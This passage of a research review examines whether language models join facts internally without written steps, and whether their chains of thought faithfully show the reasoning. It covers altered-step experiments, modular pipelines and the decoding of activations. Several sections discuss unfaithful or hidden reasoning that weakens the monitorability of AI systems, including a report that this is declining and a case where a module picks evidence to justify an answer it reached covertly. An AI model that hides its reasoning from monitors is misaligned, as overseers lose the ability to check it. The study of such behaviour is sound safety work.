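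Brauer and colleagues tested a harder task that also needs no outside knowledge. One of their problems asks for 3da − 79, given that ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. The model has to work out that da is 81 to get the answer, 164. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, solved 31% of such problems immediately and 61% when the prompt included filler.

Smaller models can fail at much simpler tasks. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then three statements that each said a new person was born in the same year as one of them. For example, given that Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year.

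The whole prompt is about 100 tokens long, and a guess among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. Nearly all the models scored within five points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers, the standard design for language models, did better, at about 50%. If they guessed whenever they failed to join the facts, they joined them in a share p of cases such that

p + (1 − p) / 3 = 0.5

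which gives p = 0.25. Even this advantage mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The hard part was the second hop, since every model could recall a directly stated birth year almost perfectly in a short prompt.

A reader's size is a poor guide to whether it can join facts. Llama 3 8B has about as many parameters as Allen-Zhu's largest models, but it did join some facts in its prompt. The tasks differed, as did the training. Allen-Zhu tested models that had only learned to predict text, whereas Balesni and colleagues used a version of Llama that Meta had also trained to follow instructions. Meta had also used far more text. It trained the closely related Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models.

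Much smaller models can learn to connect facts without writing them down if they are trained to do it. Allen-Zhu describes earlier experiments with networks of under 100 million parameters, in which a modified Transformer learned an artificial multi-hop task almost perfectly from examples designed to teach it. This supports Malon and Bai's worry that joint training could teach even a small reader to connect facts.

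### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Even when a model knows each fact, it often fails to combine them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested two models on MQuAKE, a dataset with questions of two to four hops. The table gives the percentage of multi-hop questions that each model answered correctly, counting only questions for which it knew every single fact:

| Hops | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | Llama 3 8B |
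|---|---|---|
| Two | 44% of 531 | 59% of 1,029 |
| Three | 27% of 499 | 41% of 807 |
| Four | 19% of 220 | 41% of 672 |

Some correct answers may come from shortcuts, because sorting the questions this way doesn't remove answers that a model had memorized whole. The failures are easier to interpret. Llama 3 8B had learned both facts but failed to answer correctly on 420 two-hop questions.

Experiments with small networks suggest why this happens. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network from scratch on 40,000 facts about made-up entities. The training data also contained two-hop questions, but 5% of the facts never appeared in any of them. After long training, the network could answer new two-hop questions even if the first fact came from this 5%, but not if the second did.

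Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to the upper layers. In the earlier example, when a network is asked where Hay was born, its lower layers already arrive at Showing, and the upper layers only need to turn that result into an output word. When the network is asked where Russ's spouse was born, the lower layers arrive at Hay, and the upper layers have to find Hay's birthplace, which training on the single fact never taught them to do. In support of this account, a linear formula could predict the network's final state from its state at the fifth layer almost perfectly for single-hop questions, but less well for two-hop ones.

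This experiment is some of the best evidence for Malon and Bai's decision to train the reader on single-hop questions. A network that has learned a fact only in isolation may be unable to use it as the second step of a chain. But the experiment tested facts the network had to recall from memory, and a reader receives its facts in the prompt.

The limit also depends on the network's design. Zhang and colleagues built a looped version, which passes its results through the same layers a second time so that the layers can treat "Hay" as a new input. On data from Wikidata, this version answered 66% of two-hop questions in which neither fact had appeared in a two-hop question during training. Training the original network's upper layers further also helped, using only single facts presented as internal states instead of words. A reader trained only on single-hop questions may therefore still be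 able to join facts.

### Reading the hidden steps

If a language model joins facts internally, a researcher may be able to recover the intermediate result from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Yang and colleagues tried this on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, using a method called Patchscopes, which copies activations into a second prompt that gets the model to put their content into words. They copied the activations at the end of phrases such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" and checked whether the model produced the year. The model produced the intermediate result more often when it was a country than when it was a year, which fits the higher scores that models get on questions about countries.

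Brauer and colleagues recovered hidden values from two much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They worked with the filler positions, where the visible text contains nothing useful, and proceeded in four steps:

1. At each layer and filler position, they applied the model's final output step to the activations, as if that layer were the last, to get a score for every possible token.
2. They subtracted the average scores over many examples, which removed tokens that appear regardless of the question.
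3. They combined the remaining scores across positions and kept the 50 highest-ranking tokens.
4. They gave this list to another language model, which picked out the likely intermediate values.

The procedure found the right values in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and task. Without the second model, the right values were among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of cases. The tasks included the equations, where every value comes from the prompt.

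The decoded values can also show where a model went wrong. DeepSeek V3 had to add two numbers from memory, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When its answer was wrong, the activations often still contained both numbers but not their sum.

Finding a value in the activations doesn't prove that the model used it. Brauer and colleagues therefore took 409 pairs of equation problems that had the same arithmetic but different intermediate values, and copied the stored activations at the filler positions from one problem to the other. This changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases, and in 6.4% the model gave the answer to the other problem. The activations at those positions did affect the answer, but replacing them more often disrupted it than changed it to the other problem's answer.

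A pipeline could in principle use such methods to add the reader's hidden steps to its log, but it would need access to the reader's activations, which providers of proprietary models generally don't offer. Brauer and colleagues also chose tasks with clear intermediate values, which many real questions lack.

The decoded steps may not come in the order a person expects. Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes on four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. They could decode the final answer at the question's last word from about layer 4 on average, but could decode the first intermediate entity at the question's subject only from about layer 6. They suggest that the model recalls many related facts early, including the answer, and that later layers select among them. This reversed order did not appear in two-hop questions and became more common with more hops. A list of decoded entities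 would therefore show what the network represented, but might not show how it got from one to the next.

### Answers the reader already knows

A reader that remembers enough from training may not need the passages. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) continued training models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on the Wikipedia articles behind HotpotQA. They then tested the models on the dataset's easy questions without any passages. Depending on how they had grouped the articles in training, accuracy ranged from 57% to 72% on these questions and from 62% to 79% on a sample of 2WikiMultiHopQA.

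The models first wrote out the articles they recalled, and did worse without that step, so this isn't latent reasoning in the sense used here. Most of HotpotQA's easy questions also need only one article. But language models usually learn from Wikipedia, so a general-purpose reader may well have seen the articles behind a test question. If it has, a correct answer doesn't show that it used the passage in its prompt.

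The articles the models recalled also did not reliably show how they reached their answers. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 72.3% on HotpotQA, but when it named a relevant article, the text it wrote out failed to match the real one in 30.8% of cases. Some of its correct answers therefore probably came with an inaccurate account of the evidence.

A reader can also hide a missing step in the log by filling it in from memory. For example, a generator might write "Where is the high school that Randall Cunningham II attended?" when the reader receives only the paragraph about Bishop Gorman. A SQuAD reader would have to guess that this is the right school. A large language model may remember that it is, and would then do the first hop internally. If the follow-up question names Bishop Gorman instead, the reader doesn't need to connect two facts.

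### What freezing preserves

Freezing a reader preserves the abilities it already has, so the effect depends on the reader. A small reader trained only on single-hop questions may be unable to join facts, and freezing would leave it that way. A large language model can already join facts and has stored facts to join, and it keeps both when frozen.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without written steps. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this hidden reasoning.

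The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, has measured how far this has gone. In its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures for mathematics. Without written steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take up to about six minutes. Math problems aren't questions about passages, but a model that can do this much unwritten reasoning would probably have little difficulty with the pasted question.

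A pipeline can therefore lose its protection without anyone training the reader. If a designer replaces one frozen model with a newer one, the log may look the same even though the new reader can join facts that the old one couldn't. The pipeline then relies mostly on the narrow interface to keep the reasoning visible, but the interface can't withhold facts the reader remembers.

To test a particular reader, a tester could use invented names, as Balesni and colleagues did. The tester could rename Cunningham and his school throughout the texts, add paragraphs about other invented schools, and give the reader the pasted question. The reader couldn't rely on memory, and it would need the school's name to choose the right paragraph. If it regularly answered correctly without writing any steps, it would not be a single-hop reader, frozen or not. A failure would be evidence only about questions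 and prompts like those in the test, since adding filler or repeating the question can raise a model's score considerably.

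## Experiments that alter the written steps

A reader that can join facts internally may still rely on a written step when it has one. Tests of latent reasoning remove the written steps, so they measure whether a model can answer without them. To find out whether a model uses the steps when it has them, researchers change, delete or hide one and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that if a model depends on a step, changing that step should change the answer in a predictable way.

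### Swapping the school in the running example

Suppose a tester invents Copper Wash High School, writes a paragraph that places it in Henderson, Nevada, and changes the follow-up question to "where is copper wash high school located?" One reader receives only this question and the paragraphs about Copper Wash and Bishop Gorman. A second reader also receives the original question and the Cunningham paragraph, which still names Bishop Gorman.

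| Answer after the swap | First reader (follow-up only) | Second reader (also has the original question and first premise) |
|---|---|---|
| Henderson | It used the name in the follow-up | It followed the written step even though the premise contradicts it |
| Summerlin | It ignored the name | It worked out the school itself, or it noticed the error and corrected it |

An unchanged answer is easy to interpret for the first reader. Nothing in its input mentions Cunningham, so it can't know that the name is wrong, and "Summerlin" means that the name made no difference. (The tester should vary the order of the paragraphs in case the reader simply prefers the first one.)

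The same answer from the second reader is ambiguous. The reader may ignore follow-up questions and always work from the original question. Or it may rely on the follow-up in normal runs and have gone back to the premise here only because the two disagreed. In that case, the log of a normal run would be faithful, but the test would make it look unfaithful.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines the two extremes. Let e₁ be the original problem and e₂ the written step:

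stepwise reasoning: answer = f₂(e₂), whatever e₁ is

skip-step reasoning: answer = f(e₁), whatever e₂ is

Here f₂ gives the answer that follows from the step, and f the answer that follows from the original problem. The first reader can't skip the step because it never receives e₁. The second reader could answer from the step, the original problem, or both. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) notes that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, removing one step may disrupt only 1/k of them. A reader that used both the follow-up and its own reasoning would then seem to ignore the follow-up.

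The tester could also restore the follow-up and change the Cunningham paragraph to name Copper Wash. If the second reader then answered Henderson, it must have taken the school from the premise. But this edit also creates a conflict, and a reader may behave differently in a conflict than when everything agrees. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) measured both behaviors on the same examples and found that how much a model uses its written reasoning does not reveal how it responds when that reasoning contradicts the current evidence.

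### Cutting reasoning short and adding mistakes

The best-known early experiments are in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A language model with 175 billion parameters answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions after writing out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for the answer again. In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there.

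In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those people own at least four, and the model must find the share of the whole population that owns at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the mistake inserted into the written steps changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67%, a wrong option. It followed the altered step even though the question still gave the correct figure.

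For each test, they calculated the area over the curve, which is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where they cut or altered the reasoning. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed. The table shows four of the eight sets:

| Questions | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
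| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model could answer the easy science questions without reasoning, and its answers mostly did not depend on the steps it had written. On the logic questions, the written reasoning often changed its answer but improved accuracy by only one point, so a model's answers can depend on steps that hardly help.

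Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest using a less capable model when faithful reasoning matters, which supports Malon and Bai's choice of a small reader.

They also tested whether the exact wording of the reasoning carried hidden information. It probably didn't, because accuracy barely changed when a model with no access to the question paraphrased the reasoning. The same check would suit a question writer trained by reward. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't help their model, but Brauer and colleagues have since found that meaningless filler helps several newer, larger models.

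### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

If a model ignores its reasoning because it can answer the question directly, one remedy is to keep the question away from it while it works on the steps. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this with an early Claude model. Their method, factored decomposition, works as follows:

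1. The model receives the question and writes a list of sub-questions, some of which refer to the answers of others.
2. It answers each sub-question that is ready in a separate context, meaning a fresh call that includes neither the original question nor the other sub-questions.
3. It inserts these answers into the remaining sub-questions and repeats the process until it has enough information.
4. A final call receives the original question and all the sub-questions with their answers.

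Deciding whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, takes three calls. One returns 1996 for The Shins, another returns 2004 for Paramore, and the last compares the two years.

They compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought and with decomposition in a single context, where the model writes and answers the sub-questions in one go. The figures are averages over 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets:

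| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change with a biased prompt | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Using separate contexts gave the best results on all three measures of faithfulness, but accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with a chain of thought. It was still slightly higher than the 79.7% for answering without reasoning when the prompt included worked examples.

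Most of the increase in how often a mistake changed the answer came from writing sub-questions at all, and answering them in separate contexts added only five points. Separate contexts made more difference in the tests that cut the reasoning short and those that biased the prompt. In one of the biased prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by 21.3 points with a chain of thought, 29.1 with sub-questions in one context, and 9.2 with separate contexts. The calls that answered the sub-questions never received the suggestion, so it couldn't influence them.

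Even 33.6% is far from complete reliance. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that more than two-thirds of the altered reasoning contained mistakes that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that share also holds for separate contexts, at most about half of those mistakes changed the answer. The final call still includes the original question, so the model can override or ignore the sub-answers.

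The experiment also differs from Malon and Bai's pipeline. The prompts contained no passages, so the model answered sub-questions from memory. Radhakrishnan and colleagues limited their HotpotQA questions to yes-or-no questions, which are comparisons rather than bridge questions. The model also sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense on its own, then wrote it again after getting no useful answer.

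### Hiding the question from the module that draws the inference

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, restricted the input further by splitting each reasoning step between two modules. The selection module receives the question and all the available facts, and picks a few of those facts. The inference module receives only the selected facts, without the question, and writes a new fact that follows from them. The system adds this fact to the others and repeats the process for a fixed number of steps. The last inference is the answer.

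For the question of what Emily is afraid of, the selection module picks "emily is a wolf" and the fact that wolves are afraid of mice. The inference module then writes "emily is afraid of mice". It doesn't receive the question, so it can't skip straight to an answer. The selection module can't make up a helpful fact either, because it only ranks existing facts.

In the running example, the selection module could pick the sentence about Cunningham's school and the one about the school's location. The inference module would then write that Cunningham attended a high school in Summerlin. This would join two facts, which Malon and Bai's reader must not do, but the log would contain both facts and the conclusion.

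Malon and Bai rely on a reader that lacks multi-hop ability, whereas Creswell and colleagues limit what a capable model can use. Creswell and colleagues' first system also kept its language model frozen, but its answer is connected to the displayed facts because the input is restricted, not because the model is frozen.

Hiding the question did not make the system less accurate. On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.75% with Selection-Inference, 41.32% with a chain of thought and 2.94% when answering directly. A model forty times larger reached 44.03% with a chain of thought. Both models are weak by current standards, and splitting the task probably helps such models more than it would help a recent one.

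The system can waste steps on inferences that don't help. In one example, the first step in answering a question about a lion's color concluded that swans are often gray, though a later step still reached the right answer. The selection module also remains opaque. It has the question and every fact, so it could work out the answer internally and then choose facts that lead the inference module to that answer. The log would then give a valid argument for the answer without showing how the selection module chose its facts.

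### A final module that cannot answer alone

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) describes the successor system, which adds a module called the halter to decide when to stop. The halter first receives the question and the latest inference, and classifies the inference as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question. If it is sufficient, the halter receives a second prompt with the inference and the answer options but not the question, and selects the option that best matches the inference. If the system never reaches a sufficient inference, it answers "Unknown".

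Creswell and Shanahan trained each module separately and never trained the whole system to produce correct final answers. Training the modules together could have taught them to leave reasoning out of the log.

One experiment tested whether the system used its evidence by replacing the facts for each school science question with facts from another question. The system's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 9.4%. A second model, which wrote a whole proof and then an answer with the question available throughout, saw its accuracy fall from 64.6% to 30.0%. Its remaining correct answers presumably came from memory or guessing.

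A second test used logic problems with the facts removed and the rules left in. The modular system's accuracy fell by 48.8 points and the proof-writing model's by only 4.3. The comparison favors the modular system, which could answer "Unknown" and did so in 69.7% of cases. The proof-writing model had to answer true or false, so it would be right about half the time by guessing. Even so, its small loss shows that it had made little use of the facts.

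These restrictions had little effect on accuracy. With the same halter and a search over possible steps, the modular system scored 83.2% on science questions when given only the relevant facts, and 72.9% when the facts included distractors. A version that wrote the whole proof with access to the question scored 82.9% and 76.2%. But with distractors, that version invented facts in 40% of its proofs, while the modular system did so in almost none.

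### Altered steps in newer models

Swapping one name for another gives a clearer result than adding an arbitrary mistake, because the tester knows which answer the altered step should produce. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) did this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* with chains of two to six lookups between made-up names. The model received all the facts and wrote the result of each lookup as a numbered step. They then replaced one result with another name, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue.

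When a name in a written step was replaced, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, gave the answer implied by the new name in 88.2% of cases. The question and the correct fact were still in the prompt, so the model could have corrected the step but rarely did. It relied on the written steps much more than Radhakrishnan and colleagues found, although a model following a list of lookups has few other ways to reach an answer.

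Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane then left the text unchanged and replaced the model's activations at the written name with those from a run that contained the other name. This changed the answer as predicted in 76.9% of cases. They conclude that edits to the text overstate how much a model relies on its steps. But replacing the activations for the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, so part of the difference between the text and activation tests may come from the method. With an even smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the activation test's success rate fell from 68% on two lookups to 30% on six. The smaller model therefore relied on its steps less, the opposite of Lanham and colleagues' result.

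Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that a model relied far less on its written steps when problems were easy. They inserted a mistake into correct reasoning by Google's Gemma-2-9B, removed everything after it, and made the model continue. The mistake led to a wrong answer on 3.9% of school math problems, 22.3% of exam questions, and 40.9% of harder reasoning tasks. The math problems had different kinds of mistakes from the other two sets, but the harder tasks still produced more wrong answers than the exam questions when the kinds of mistakes were the same.

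The difference between the two studies may come from how easily a model can recover from an altered step. A model can solve a school math problem again from the question, but a chain of made-up names gives it no familiar pattern to use. The second reader in the swapped-school example probably falls between these two cases, since it has the premise and needs to find only one name there.

Jia and Mu also tried to separate models that ignore a mistake from models that correct it. They counted a continuation as a correction if it included a remark such as "wait, the problem says 3, not 7", and as a bypass if it returned to the right reasoning without comment. But among continuations that avoided the error, the share classified as bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions given to the model that judged them. Two people who labeled 500 examples agreed on 97.4% of them, and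 they often saw a bypass where the judging model had seen a correction. A reader that returns only a short phrase such as "Summerlin" would give a judge even less evidence for telling the two apart.

Models trained specifically to reason make this problem worse. Jia and Mu found that in one such model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, fewer mistakes reached the answer because the model had learned to check its own work. Checking makes its answers more reliable, but the model would score as less faithful on a test that counts only changed answers.

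Retrieval systems show large differences between models too. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) tested a method in which a model writes structured reasoning to resolve conflicts in retrieved text. Inserted mistakes reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 78.1% to 28.0%, a relative drop of 64.1%. For three Claude models, the relative drop was between −3% (a slight rise in accuracy) and 7%. The method made the Claude models more accurate as well, but the paper concludes that this gain can't be credited to the written reasoning. The paper reports no significance tests for these figures. The drop for Gemini may also be overstated, because the inserted mistake did more damage than deleting the later steps did.

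### Objections to these tests

An inserted mistake can make a text unnatural, and a model may respond to the oddness instead of the content. Cutting the reasoning short avoids this. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect as a change in the probability of the answer. With q as the question, a as the answer and r₁ to rₙ as the steps:

effect of step i and everything after it = log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

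Suppose a reader gives Summerlin a probability of 0.9 with the follow-up question and 0.6 without it. Its top answer is the same both times, but the measure is log(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.41, which indicates that the question had some influence. Even a large effect doesn't show that the model used a step for the reason stated in that step.

Measuring only accuracy can also miss the effect of altering a retrieved passage. *CUE-R* (2026) alters one retrieved item at a time and notes that an answer can stay correct while the reasoning or the model's confidence changes. *RFEval* (2026) adds the requirement that the reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion, before and after the alteration. A model would fail this test if it accepted an inserted mistake in its reasoning and then gave its old answer without explaining the switch.

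A more basic objection is that a faithfulness score may largely track whether answers are correct. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined a benchmark in which people had labeled reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. Most of the unfaithful examples had wrong answers, so a measure could seem to detect unfaithfulness when it was mainly predicting errors. This is a bigger problem for tests meant to flag individual logs than for comparisons of two designs on the same questions.

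Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not independently check how their model really reasoned. Each of their tests can rule out one way the written steps might be unfaithful, but passing all of them does not prove that the steps are faithful.

### Hiding the reasoning instead of the question

If accuracy is the main goal, the opposite restriction can work better. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026), an agent reads passages one at a time and keeps a list of its conclusions and a list of what it still needs to find. When it finishes, a fresh call to the same model receives the original question and the text of every passage the agent read, but not the lists or the agent's proposed answer.

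One question asks for the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. According to the passages, his mother was Eleanor de Bohun, and her sister was Mary de Bohun. In a run that Diehl and Lim show, the agent found both facts but proposed the wrong person. The fresh call then correctly answered Mary de Bohun. A person reading the agent's conclusions would see a wrong answer followed by the correct one, with no step explaining the change.

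On 1,000 HotpotQA questions that required searching Wikipedia, the fresh call's answers scored 21.20 F1 points higher than the agent's own answers with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, and 6.88 points higher with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Both answers came after the same search, so better retrieval can't explain the gain, though differences in the prompts might explain some of it.

The agent's lists still matter because they guide the search. With Haiku 4.5, hiding them from the agent during the search lowered F1 on MuSiQue by 4.83 points. The lists can therefore help explain why the system read a passage, but not how it got from the passages to the answer. On 17.9% to 36.8% of questions, depending on the model and dataset, the final call failed despite having all the evidence, and the log does not show why.

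### Separate contexts and stronger models

The 2026 experiments with altered steps don't show whether separate contexts still help, because Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, like Jia and Mu, kept the question and the reasoning in a single context. Some Claude models barely reacted to inserted mistakes, which suggests that stronger models may need the separation more, since they can reach an answer without the steps.

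Part of the benefit should last no matter how capable models become. A model that never receives the original question can't answer it directly, and a user's suggestion can't influence a call that doesn't include it. But a stronger model may guess the original question from a sub-question, or fill in a missing fact from memory.

The final call is the weak point in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' design because it includes the original question. A strong model could answer that question from memory and disregard the sub-answers. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) instructs the final model to defer entirely to the sub-answers and not to reason about the question again, but the model still sees the question and could answer it from memory anyway. Creswell and Shanahan's halter is safer because its last prompt leaves the question out.

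A pipeline may not need a final call for bridge questions, since SupportChain lost little on MuSiQue without its final reader. For comparison questions, a module like Fu and colleagues' Comparator can work from only the question and the two values. If a tester replaced one of those values, a reader that still gave the old answer would be using its memory or ignoring the values.
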